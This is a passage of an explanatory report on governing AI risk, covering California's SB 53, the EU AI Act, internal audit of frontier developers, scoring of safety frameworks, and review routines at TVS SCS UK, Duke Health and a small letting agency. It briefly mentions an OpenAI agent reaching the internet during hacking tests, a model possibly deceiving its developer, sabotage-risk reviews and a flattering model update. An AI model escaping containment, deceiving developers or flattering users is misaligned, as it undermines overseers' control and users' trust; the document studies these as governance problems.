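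Delaney and colleagues also want companies to report how much AI-written code goes into use without human review, whether AI helps decide if a training run can proceed, and how many people can use versions without safety filters. They say a company should give the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and explain any evidence it leaves out. It would put details of its defences against insiders in a separate confidential annex, because publishing them would help a dishonest employee. These requests are demanding, but Anthropic's risk reports already contain many of the assessments. The request for reporting on insiders goes furthest beyond current practice.

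The proposal seems too lenient in requiring the developer to show only that internal use does not add meaningfully to the risk from AI systems and other tools that are already public. If each new public model is a little more dangerous than the last, this standard becomes easier to meet with each release, even as the total risk grows. Delaney and colleagues chose it because it focuses attention on what the internal model adds. A regulator could keep that focus and also ask for a yearly estimate of the total risk.

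### Article 9 and a deadline that moved

Article 9 of the AI Act will affect far more companies. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. The supplier must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. This means identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, then reducing them and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The supplier must also test the system before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance, so a team with a hiring tool could not choose its fairness measure after seeing the results.

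Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires regular review but sets no interval, so a supplier can choose a month or a year. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it after entering into force on July 27, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties now begin on December 2, 2027, for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by existing EU safety rules.

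A company that had prepared on time got its safer routine early but spent the money 16 months before it had to, while one that had waited saved the money and faced no penalty. After this, managers may be slower to pay for preparations for the next deadline. The schedules for frontier developers are not completely secure either, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Whether the duties buy time or paperwork

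The best argument for a legal duty is that it strengthens the case of someone asking for a delay. Suppose Larch's head of safety wants three more weeks in June to test the new version. Under the Code, she can tell colleagues that launching on June 14 would break a commitment the company has signed, instead of having to persuade them that an uncertain harm matters more than a launch date. A bank validator working under non-binding guidance has a weaker case. Under the Code, top management should also make sure that the people responsible for risk get enough staff, money, information and computing power. For large companies, the Code recommends a structure in which the executive who supports and monitors risk management does not also run research or products.

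Meta's privacy staff grew several times over after its 2019 settlement with the FTC, which is some evidence that binding duties lead companies to commit more resources. The new AI laws have also affected the content of routines. OpenAI's 2026 compliance document uses the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53, and its written justifications follow the Code's requirements.

But a reporting duty can also produce high reported compliance and little other change, as may have happened with the surgical checklist in Ontario. A frontier developer could likewise send California a summary on time every quarter without changing how its staff use a model.

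SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can now be penalized for breaking its own framework, so a firm commitment creates much more legal risk than a vague one. Anthropic replaced some of its commitments with public goals in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law caused the change, but a cautious lawyer would have given similar advice. A minimum standard would remove much of this incentive, because a company could not escape the core duties by removing them from its framework.

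Governments also need enough experts to read the reports. The drafters of the EU safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and complained that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. They also warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the Act's computing threshold of 10^25 operations. Anthropic's August risk report had 186 pages. At that length, ten companies filing two reports a year would produce 3,720 pages, which a small expert team could read properly, but two reports on each of 300 models would come to more than 111,000 pages. New York has decided to charge developers for the cost of its office, which should help if the office can hire people who understand the filings.

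The first year has produced very little public evidence. California keeps the quarterly summaries confidential, and its first anonymised report on incidents is not due before January 2027. New York's equivalent follows a year later. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack concerns inadequate safeguards, so it may reveal little about whether the filings are useful.

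Supporters of SB 53 see it as a first step. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with structured transparency and building evidence for later regulation. This is reasonable because, as Ziosi and colleagues write, the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. A law that prescribed particular tests in 2025 might already be requiring the wrong ones. But the approach depends on the right events being reported to the government, and the Hugging Face attack raises doubts about whether they will be. The attack caused no known deaths and no known damage near $1 billion. It might count as a model deceiving its developer, but California excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to produce. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, not their honesty, so lawyers could argue over whether the exclusion applies. The EU's five-day category explicitly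 includes cyberattacks, but OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible.

New York could close some of these gaps without a new law. Its office may consider additional reporting requirements that help safety and transparency, according to the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026). The office could ask developers to report near misses, and to send a safety argument within 14 days of giving staff a substantially riskier model. It could also ask each company to name three decisions from the past year that its risk reviews changed, which should take no more than an afternoon if the reviews are working.

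## Proposals to audit the reviews themselves

Regulators and company boards learn most of what they know about a developer's risk reviews from the people who run them. Those people may not notice that a review has stopped working, or may have reasons to keep quiet if they do. Early frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included commitments to pause if a model's safeguards were inadequate. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that a pause would be extremely costly, so the staff involved have a strong incentive to judge the safeguards adequate. They could do so wrongly and still complete every document the framework requires.

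Good paperwork can also hide an unintended failure. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that attackers broke into in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but it had not patched security flaws it knew about. A director who read only the policies would have had no reason to worry. Anthropic likewise had a detailed policy and an officer in charge of it during the 11 months when its bioweapon filters were off for contractors.

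Several researchers therefore propose that someone regularly audit the review routine itself. At the furniture retailer, the fraud analyst tried to break the chatbot. An auditor would check whether someone tries to break every high-tier system, whether the operations director acts on the objections, and whether exceptions end on their expiry dates.

### Three lines of responsibility

Many large companies, especially in finance, divide responsibility for risk among three groups, or "lines". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) sets out who would belong to each line at an AI company.

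The first line is the people who build the product and are responsible for its risks. At a research lab, this responsibility starts with the researcher who leads a project and ends with one senior executive, such as the chief scientist. The second line is the risk, legal and compliance staff, who help the developers and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, a team separate from management that examines the work of the other two lines and reports any shortcomings to the board.

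The board needs internal audit because most directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they seem to want to hear. A chief risk officer might report that a model is unlikely to help with cyberattacks, and the head of internal audit would then tell the board how far to trust the tests behind that report. Schuett's article on internal audit cites the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and who reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. The episode shows how much can depend on what directors know, though it is hard to say whether an internal auditor would have changed anything.

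When Schuett looked at AI companies in 2022, most of the big technology firms had internal audit teams, but these often neglected AI's risks to society. Medium-sized labs usually had no such team. Many stock exchanges require listed companies to have one, so a lab that goes public may set one up, but its auditors could easily spend all their time on the financial accounts.

Critics of the three lines of defense say that risk staff can work so closely with product teams that they adopt the same appetite for risk. Risk staff may also see only what the developers choose to show them. And each group may assume that another has dealt with a problem, as may have happened with JPMorgan's London Whale spreadsheets.

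There is little evidence that the model works, and the case for it, as with AI checklists, rests mostly on reasoning. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, although most large companies say they use it. There is a little more evidence on internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without an audit. But managers may simply feel safer after an audit.

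Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide the work slightly differently in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Most of them work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, and they borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Job | Three lines model | SaferAI-led framework |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which risks to take | Research and product leaders | A named senior manager for each risk, and a senior risk committee |
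| Advising and objecting | Risk, legal and compliance staff | A chief risk officer with a central risk team |
| Checking that the routine works | Internal auditors, with outside auditors as a complement | Internal auditors, with outside auditors for technical subjects |
| Overseeing executives | The board | A risk or audit committee of the board |
| Shaping everyday behaviour | No separate role | Risk culture, including protection for staff who speak up |
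| Informing outsiders | No separate role | Disclosure of risks, governance and incidents |

The SaferAI-led framework is stricter about the chief risk officer, who must not personally make the decisions that create risk. Someone who has approved a launch is badly placed to object to it later. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves such decisions, so under either scheme someone else would need to challenge them.

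Campos and colleagues also warn that risk processes can quickly become "purely performative" if no independent group checks them. They therefore treat audit as a permanent part of the structure, needed even when there are no signs of trouble.

### What an auditor would examine

The EU Code of Practice already requires its signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages its risks adequately, but lets them decide who does this and how. Gomez and colleagues think internal audit could provide this assurance, and they set out the choices a frontier developer would face.

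The auditors could start with the model, checking whether the tests for dangerous abilities show what it can really do and whether its filters withstand determined attackers. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists and can delay a release. The findings also go out of date when someone discovers a new way around the filters.

Auditors could also examine the systems around the model, such as monitoring, incident response and the protection of model weights. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of this work, and it usually interferes less with releases. OpenAI might have learned from a drill in August 2026 how slow it was to stop an agent's work, a month before an agent reached the internet. But an audit of monitoring shows only whether the company would notice an attack on its filters, not how often such attacks succeed.

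Finally, auditors could look at governance, meaning who makes the decisions, what they know at the time, and whether they follow the company's rules. This takes mainly interviews and documents, so it costs the least and causes little delay. The findings stay valid longer because committees change less often than models. This kind of audit would be a good way to find cases like the unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, but on its own it might have found nothing wrong at Equifax.

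No team can audit everything, so Gomez and colleagues suggest working backwards from a harm. Suppose criminals use the company's model to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. The auditors list each step that could lead to the attack and the control that should interrupt it. The company's tests should reveal the model's hacking ability, its filters should block the request, its monitoring should detect the misuse, and its response team should cut off the account. Each control is a candidate for an audit, and the auditors start with the riskiest.

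An illustrative plan in the paper allows 100 working days for auditing the hacking tests, 100 for the filters and 80 for incident response, which is more than one auditor can work in a year. In an illustrative finding, the company deletes conversation records under its normal retention rules before investigators can use them, which could prevent anyone from learning the cause of a serious incident. The auditors recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, such as 90 days, and the company names an owner and a deadline for the change.

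### Staff, secrets and timing

A developer that employs its own auditors keeps its secrets inside the company, and the auditors learn how teams actually work. However, outsiders may suspect that the auditors are not impartial. Independence is a particular problem if the auditors come from the safety team, because they could be judging controls they designed a few months earlier. A waiting period before they audit their old work would help, though it would leave fewer qualified people available.

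Hiring an outside firm to do everything is quicker to arrange and looks more independent. But the firm has to see much more sensitive material or accept a shallower audit, and it may hesitate to criticise a client that also buys its consulting services. A company can change this arrangement later, as the British online bank Monzo did. It fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work with outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

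Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed approach for frontier developers, in which an employee runs the audit programme and brings in specialists when necessary. The employee can see the most sensitive material, while the specialists add skill and credibility. This seems the best choice for most developers, but the two groups need clear rules about who is responsible for the findings. Otherwise, each could wait for the other to report a serious problem.

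Assurance and security conflict most sharply over access to information. Policies and organisation charts are fairly safe to share, but they show only what the company intended. Procedures show how a control is supposed to work, and could help an attacker get around it. Interviews and incident records show what people do. Gomez and colleagues cite audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, which found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures. The most sensitive material is technical, including system logs and model weights.

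A company can limit the danger without refusing access. Auditors can work in a clean room, a secured environment that they can't copy anything out of. OpenAI gave the research group Apollo Research access to the hidden reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, for a limited time and with a cap on how much it could request. Some checks need very little access. An auditor can compare digital fingerprints of two model files, without opening the weights, to find out whether customers are using the same model that staff tested. If the company still withholds something important, the auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance.

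Audits usually cover high-risk areas once a year and lower-risk areas every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues put the time between major model releases at about 110 days, so three releases could pass between yearly audits. Quarterly audits would give more recent evidence but take engineers away from safety work, and Anthropic found that testing every three months already crowded out thorough testing. A sensible compromise is to audit governance yearly, repeat checks on fast-changing controls more often, and automate log collection where possible. After an incident, a focused review takes six to eight weeks. Updating the audit plan takes little work, so the head of audit can do it every quarter.

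Deciding whom the auditors report to is easier. Internal auditors report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee, which also approves their plan. This adds almost no security risk or delay and stops executives from filtering bad news. But internal auditors can't normally block a release, so their findings matter only if directors are willing to act on them. Schuett warns that senior management can still capture the internal audit function. A board can make this harder by setting the head of audit's pay and keeping sole authority over their dismissal.

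### Two developers of different sizes

Larch's hypothetical developer now has 3,000 employees. Another company, with 140 employees, has trained Alder, a model that is less capable overall but good at finding security flaws. If each auditor has 180 days a year for audits after holidays, training and administration, the companies might choose as follows.

| | Larch (3,000 employees) | Alder (140 employees) |
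|---|---|---|
| Staff | Head of audit and five auditors, plus specialists for model tests | One auditor, plus 60 days of outside help |
| Time available | 900 days from the five auditors | 240 days |
| Scope | Eight audits of about 90 days, covering the model, systems and governance | 100 days on hacking tests, 80 on incident response, 60 on release decisions and follow-up |
| Technical access | Clean room for two auditors; outsiders see test results but not weights | Full access for the auditor; outsiders see methods and summaries |
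| Urgent reviews | 180 days in reserve | An urgent review replaces a planned one |
| Reporting line | Audit committee of the board | One independent director |

In the first year, Larch's auditors pick a random 30 of the 200 model changes that teams had classed as too small to need a full assessment. Specialists review the 30 and decide that three should have had a full assessment. That rate suggests teams misclassified about 20 of the 200, though with such a small sample the true number could be from about five to 50. Even five would justify having someone outside the team check the classifications. Three auditors finish the work in six weeks. No release has to wait for them, but customers have been using the three changes all that time.

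In a simpler test, Alder's auditor asks the on-call engineer to stop a training run at ten o'clock on a Sunday night. The written procedure allows ten minutes, but stopping the run takes 95 because the only person with the right permission is on a plane. The test takes one evening and uses up a little goodwill, and on Monday the company gives two more people that permission.

For its size, Alder's developer spends about five times as much on audit staff as Larch's. Its programme also depends heavily on one person, who may lack the skill to judge a hacking test and may find it awkward to criticise colleagues she has lunch with every day. If the company can't afford more staff, it should use its outside days on the hacking tests, where her judgment is weakest.

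### Scoring what companies have promised

Auditors also need a clear rule to compare a company's conduct with, and frontier safety frameworks often don't provide one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from the SaferAI-led framework. On each criterion, a framework scores 0% if it doesn't mention the subject and 100% if its commitment is exemplary. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". The criteria have different weights, but each of the four areas they fall into counts for a quarter of the total.

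| Area | Median score | Highest score | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The lowest overall score was 8%, for Cohere. The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best commitment on every criterion from any of the 12. Even such a company would score only 39% for analysing and evaluating risks, which suggests that some necessary methods may not exist yet. Companies could, however, raise their governance scores a great deal by adopting arrangements that others in the group have already written down.

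Nine of the 12 frameworks scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and the other three scored 10% or less. None reached 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%. Seven frameworks, including OpenAI's and Meta's, scored zero on internal audit.

These grades measure written commitments, not conduct, so a company with careful staff will score badly if its document is short, and one that promises a lot will score well even if it does little. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that they could not judge whether the promised processes were any good.

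Small differences between companies mean little. Internal audit makes up only 2.5% of the total score, so OpenAI could draw roughly level with Anthropic by adding one sentence on internal audit as firm as Microsoft's. The scoring criteria come from SaferAI's work, and SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. The researchers disclose their role at G42 and publish the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism. The scores are also becoming outdated, since Anthropic's is for its May 2025 policy, which still contained the commitment to pause.

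The scoring is probably most useful for tracking changes to a single framework. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. Google DeepMind removed a figure from one of its thresholds: an earlier version referred to AI research speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x" compared with the pace of 2020 to 2024, while the later one refers only to a substantial speedup from historical rates. An auditor could have tested the older wording against data but would struggle to show a breach of the new wording.

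### Audits that have begun

A few developers have promised audits of their routines. Microsoft's framework is subject to independent internal audit, though Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors assess AI risks or only compliance with procedure. G42 commits to internal audits and an outside audit every year. Anthropic's yearly outside review, in the version they scored, covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

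METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports address the substance, but they don't establish whether staff followed the company's procedures throughout the year. In 2025, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR relied mostly on written answers, interviews and a checklist of assumptions, and could identify where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, METR reviewed only the method of testing whether someone could retrain the model to be dangerous, and could recommend improvements without seeing the weights.

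Meta's privacy programme has had something closer to a full audit, because the FTC ordered one. Protiviti's first report shows that an outside firm can assess a very large review routine and reach an unfavourable conclusion, though the public saw only part of the report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outsiders verify developers' safety and security claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. The audits would cover released products, internal use of models, and how executives make safety decisions. The proposal describes four levels of assurance, with higher levels giving greater confidence, and recommends the first as a general baseline. If the level were published, readers would at least know how much an audit had covered, which is hard to work out from a phrase like "independently reviewed".

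Schuett regards outside auditors as a complement to internal audit because they would still have less context than employees and would usually see a company only briefly. The two could save each other a lot of time. An outside auditor with only two weeks at Larch's developer could start with the internal team's list of overdue fixes and ask who had agreed to each delay.

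## Smaller organisations and organisations that buy AI

Larch's developer can employ six auditors because it has 3,000 staff. Most organisations that use AI have no auditor for it and no risk department. They rent a model, or buy a product from a software company that rents one. The furniture retailer was in this position too, though it had a fraud analyst to lend to the project.

A buyer can't examine the training data or ask an engineer why the model behaves as it does, so it has to rely on the vendor's documents, and it rarely gets all of them. Under the EU Code, for example, the full model report goes to the AI Office, and customers see only what the developer publishes. The published results may be accurate and still be a poor guide to how the model will handle one company's records, which the developer has never seen. A software company that sells a product built on another developer's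 model may know little more than its customers and get little warning when the model changes.

A small organisation also has fewer people, so the person who found the tool may fill in the form, run the tests and decide whether the results are good enough. Even if she does this honestly, nobody else is there to challenge her decisions. Rules for large institutions don't help much. For example, US regulators aimed their 2026 model guidance mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which spares smaller banks some paperwork but leaves them to work out their own approach.

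### The evidence on startups

Deng and colleagues found that startups have a greater shortage of skilled people than large companies, based on studies that go back to 2019. The interview studies in their review had an average of 27 participants. Another 28 papers used surveys, which averaged about 200 people but varied enormously in size. The interviews can't show how much more likely a startup is than a bank to skip a fairness test. The review also concerns people who work on AI, so it is a weaker guide to companies that only buy it.

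One reason to expect the finding to hold anyway is that learning how to test a chatbot might take an employee a week, whether the company then tests one chatbot or 50. Alder's developer had the same problem with auditing.

### TVS SCS UK: extending a system that already existed

TVS Supply Chain Solutions UK manages logistics for other companies. AI is not its main business, though it is large enough to have its own AI team. *TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that the company's staff use through Microsoft Teams. When an employee asks a question, the software searches the company's files, code and project records for the ten most similar passages, and a large language model writes an answer from them. The company chose not to use outside integrators or ready-made products because it thought they would make it less agile.

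Much of the risk in this design comes from things the company controls. An outdated delivery procedure will produce a wrong answer whichever model the company uses. If someone has left a salary file open to all staff, an assistant that can search it will make it much easier to find.

The company wanted an AI management system that met ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard for directing an organisation's AI work. It already had formal systems for information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and environmental management. Its staff therefore began by comparing the standard's requirements with what they already did, and marked AI risks, monitoring and continuous improvement for special attention.

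| Area | What the company could reuse | What it had to add |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership, roles, training and documents | Its existing management systems | Nothing it marked as a focus |
| Data and cybersecurity | Processes for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard | Alignment with the AI standard |
| AI risks | Periodic scoring of risks by likelihood and impact | A library of research to keep the list of risks current |
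| Monitoring | No AI measures mentioned | Usage figures for the assistant, with safety measures to follow |
| Improvement | No AI process mentioned | Feedback interviews, evaluation and technical documentation |

Keeping up with current risks was one of the main difficulties. To help with this, the AI team collected research reviews and case studies that anyone in the company can read or query through the assistant. This is a sensible use of the assistant, but the collection affects a risk assessment only when someone reads a paper and decides that it is relevant to a warehouse. A company without an AI team would probably get more from spending an hour reading its vendor's release notes and a few incident reports.

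The monitoring was at an early stage. It counted messages and users, timed the responses, and broke down use by department and job title. The number of prompts exceeded 500 in March and April 2025 and 250 in May and June. Staff may have lost interest or stopped trusting the answers, but the count can't show which. None of the indicators measures whether an answer was right. Reyero Lobo and colleagues present them as a starting point for performance and safety measures, such as a channel for reporting incidents.

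Interviews with 24 members of the IT department were more informative. Thirteen wanted more technical detail, particularly developers working in an old programming language with little documentation. Eight raised concerns, including job security and the disclosure of clients' information. However, the interviews covered only IT staff, and a transport planner might trust a confident wrong answer that a developer would question.

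The company was still putting the system in place when the paper came out, and the paper does not report any certification or any harm the system prevented. Three of its six authors work at the company. The paper also lists standards for ten topics in the EU's AI Act. Five of those standards were unpublished in August 2025. ISO/IEC 42001 is not on the list, so adopting it would not by itself show that the company complies with the Act.

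For an organisation that already has a risk review system, extending it to cover AI is a good approach. Staff know the forms, somebody already runs the meetings, and managers don't have to set up another committee. But the AI review may inherit the old system's priorities. Information security staff, for example, are used to asking who can see a document and may not think to ask whether an AI assistant has misread it.

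### Duke Health: registering and testing each tool

Duke Health, a health system in North Carolina, both develops and buys clinical algorithms. Since January 2021 it has been adding them to its review programme, Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. Duke starts from the individual tool, whereas TVS SCS UK started from a standard for the whole organisation.

Under Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*, the first step is to register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care. This includes both machine learning and the formulas and rules that clinicians wrote from experience. The broad rule avoids arguments about what counts as AI, and it covers bad formulas, which can hurt patients just as bad neural networks can.

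*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) describes the four phases a tool then goes through. Developers first measure the tool's performance on past records. In the second phase, a silent evaluation, the tool runs on live clinical data but sends no alerts to clinical teams. A small group of users then tries it, and Duke compares the results with an existing standard. Finally, Duke deploys it more widely and monitors it regularly.

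*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a review, describes the checkpoints throughout this process as stop points. The committee can therefore stop a tool before anyone connects it to live records if it did badly on old ones, or after the silent trial if it fails on current patients.

The silent trial is particularly useful for a buyer because a vendor's figures can be correct but misleading. Suppose a vendor sells an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It flags 80% of patients who have sepsis and 10% of those who don't. The vendor tested it in an intensive care unit, but the buyer wants it for ordinary wards, where sepsis is rarer. Even if both rates stay the same on those wards, a larger share of the alerts will be false.

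| | Vendor's test | Buyer's wards |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 14% |

The tool works as the vendor promised in both places, but on the wards six alerts in seven are false. Nurses would soon learn to ignore it. A silent trial reveals the false alarm rate without interrupting anyone. Its results are also easier to interpret than those collected after launch, when doctors act on the alerts and early treatment may stop a patient from getting worse, making a correct alert look false. But the trial can't show how staff will respond to the alerts, so the small-scale test follows it.

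Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft form for a fast-track review, lists the evidence a team might bring before clinical use. The evidence includes results on prospective data, a check against a small sample of patients' charts, and an assessment of the harm from false alarms, missed cases and hallucinations. The team also proposes how often to monitor the tool and what would lead Duke to update or retire it. Few of the other routines decide in advance when to retire a system. Duke does not treat clearance by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as enough evidence, and the list includes validation results from a test environment even for cleared algorithms.

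The draft form sets no fixed interval for monitoring. Duke Health's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024) is a later review in which the team reports on current performance, clinical impact and adoption. *AEGIS*, a paper on a competing automated system, classes Duke's monitoring as periodic human review and finds no specified method for detecting drift, a gradual change in performance. That comparison is not independent, but periodic review does leave the same kind of gap as Anthropic's schedule.

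Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment*, reported that Duke's programme was managing 52 models. That count predates the spread of generative AI in hospitals, so the current number is probably higher. Overseeing the 52 models required a committee and three specialised subcommittees, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. The programme also draws on the university's statisticians and medical researchers, but a rural hospital with two IT staff could not call on such experts.

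A shared set of criteria helps keep so many reviews consistent. *Translating ethical and quality principles* describes a guide that covers clinical value and safety, fairness, usability, transparency and regulatory compliance, with examples of the evidence for each. The paper illustrates the guide with four technologies that Duke reviewed. These examples show that reviewers can use the guide, but not that it made patients safer. Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2024) lists knowing in advance what information a review will need as a benefit of good governance. A hospital that knows this can ask the vendor for the evidence while it is still deciding whether to sign.

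Duke's purchase of a note-taking tool shows how the process can work for generative AI. The tool, made by Abridge, listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. Eric Poon, Duke's chief health information officer, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Duke Health’s Eric Poon, M.D., on Roll-Out of AI-Based Documentation Tool* (2025) that Duke first ran a small safety pilot. It then tried two competing products with 160 clinicians before making the winner available to 5,000. Poon said Duke doesn't ask teams to prove "to the nth degree" that a tool works before they try it, but they must show that it helps before they can continue.

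This is a reasonable way to avoid long arguments about predictions. However, Poon said the decision was easy largely because clinicians were enthusiastic, and he didn't report how often the notes contained mistakes. Doctors will naturally like a product that helps them finish work on time, so their enthusiasm doesn't show that the notes are accurate. People who tried OpenAI's flattering update liked it too. The earlier safety pilot may have measured errors, and if so, those results deserve more weight than the satisfaction scores.

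Buyers should be similarly careful with claims that a vendor has removed bias from a product. Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 studies, published up to November 2022, of ways to reduce bias in healthcare algorithms. Most reported success, but none had tested the method in real clinical use. A hospital that accepts such a claim without checking it on its own patients may well be relying on a method that has not been tested in practice.

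### A routine for 40 people

A much smaller organisation can keep the most useful parts of these routines. One hypothetical example is a letting agency that has 40 employees and manages 2,600 flats. It wants to buy an assistant that labels tenants' repair requests as urgent or routine and drafts replies. The vendor is a property-software company that pays a frontier developer for access to the underlying model.

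The operations manager starts an inventory. She asks each team which AI tools it uses, then checks the company card statements for any that people forgot. She finds nine tools, including a free app that one employee uses to transcribe phone calls with tenants. Six do nothing more serious than tidy up adverts, so each gets a few lines in the inventory. The other three handle tenants' messages or data, so each needs a one-page form with a test.

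| Question | Answer for the repairs assistant |
|---|---|
| What does it do, and who owns it? | Sorts requests and drafts replies; the head of repairs |
| What can it see, and what can it do alone? | Names, addresses and messages; it can sort requests but can't send a reply or book a contractor |
| Whom could a mistake hurt? | A tenant whose gas leak waits until Monday |
| What has the vendor told us? | It deletes messages after 30 days and gives no notice of model changes |
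| How will we test it? | On 200 old requests, 30 of them emergencies; it may not miss any emergency |
| How do we switch it off? | Anyone on the repairs desk can send all requests back to the shared inbox |
| Who approved it, and on what conditions? | Blank until the managing director decides |

The agency can still buy the assistant even though the vendor doesn't give notice of model changes, but it should count the lack of notice against any use that depends on the model staying the same. For example, the agency can let the assistant draft replies that an employee will read, but not let it close requests.

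On the first test, the assistant marks one emergency as routine, a tenant's message about a "funny smell" by the cooker. The agency adds a rule that sends any message mentioning smells, gas, sparks or water near a socket straight to a person, and on the second run the system catches all 30 emergencies. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the staff wrote the rule after seeing the message the assistant had missed. Even 30 successes on new emergencies would be compatible with a miss rate of about 10%, by the 3/*n* rule the fraud analyst used.

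The form now goes to an outside reader, a repairs manager at another firm 40 miles away. She and the agency read each other's forms in confidence. A non-executive director or a paid consultant could do the same job, but the IT contractor who recommended the product should not. The repairs manager objects that 30 emergencies are too few and asks for an employee to look through the routine pile every afternoon. Her objections carry some weight because the managing director has promised to answer each one in writing before launch. He accepts the daily check as a condition of launch.

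A change or an incident triggers a new review. A change means a new tool, a new model version, or new data or powers for a tool the agency already has. Incidents include near misses that an employee happened to catch.

Every quarter, the operations manager spends an hour updating the inventory, two hours rerunning the saved requests, and two hours reading 40 recent requests with their draft replies. In the last hour, she checks the vendor's notices and any expired exceptions. The estimates below allow for four changes and two incidents a year.

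| Task | Hours in first year | Hours in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Building the inventory | 8 | 0 |
| Short entries for six low-risk tools | 3 | 0 |
| Forms and tests for three other tools | 18 | 0 |
| Four changes, at three hours each | 12 | 12 |
| Two incidents, at four hours each | 8 | 8 |
| Four quarterly checks, at six hours each | 24 | 24 |
| **Total for staff** | **73** | **44** |
| Outside reader, at two hours a form | 10 | 4 |

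In the first year, the review routine takes one employee about two working weeks, or roughly 0.1% of the agency's working time. The reader sees five forms that year and two in each later year. The estimate for testing is the most likely to be too low, because finding and labelling 200 old requests is tedious. The total also leaves out the time spent on safeguards. Looking through the routine pile for ten minutes on each of 250 working days adds about 42 hours, nearly as much as the whole review routine takes in a later year. The agency should include that time when it decides whether the assistant is worth buying.

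### What the small routine would miss

The manager would miss most rare mistakes in her quarterly reading. Suppose the agency receives 6,000 requests a year, and one in 1,000 of the assistant's draft replies wrongly tells a tenant to pay for a repair, which makes about six a year. The manager reads 160 drafts a year, so she has about a 15% chance of seeing any of the six. The employees who send the replies should catch some of the others, but they will get less careful after a few hundred good drafts.

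The agency would also struggle to notice unfair treatment. If 12 of its 200 test messages came from tenants with limited English, the assistant might sort one of those 12 wrongly and nine of the other 188, giving error rates of about 8% and 5%. The difference could easily be chance. The agency could write 50 more test messages in imperfect English, with help from tenants or staff who speak other languages, but it still couldn't tell whether a problem came from the model's training or from the vendor's instructions to the model.

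If the vendor replaces the model the day after a quarterly check, a new fault could go undetected for almost three months. Rerunning just the 30 emergencies in each of the other eight months would take perhaps half an hour each time, or four hours a year, and is probably the best addition the agency could make.

Some tools will be missing from the inventory because the manager can't inspect people's phones, though a written rule and an approved alternative would help. The agency can't inspect the vendor's security either, and will hear about a stolen database only when the vendor tells it. The agency can limit the damage by sending the assistant a flat's reference number instead of the tenant's name.

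The routine also depends too much on the operations manager. She keeps the inventory, runs the tests and prepares the forms, so the outside reader mainly sees the risks she has thought of. If she leaves in March, the April check may not happen. A second employee should do one of the four checks each year, both to learn how and because he will ask about things she has stopped noticing.

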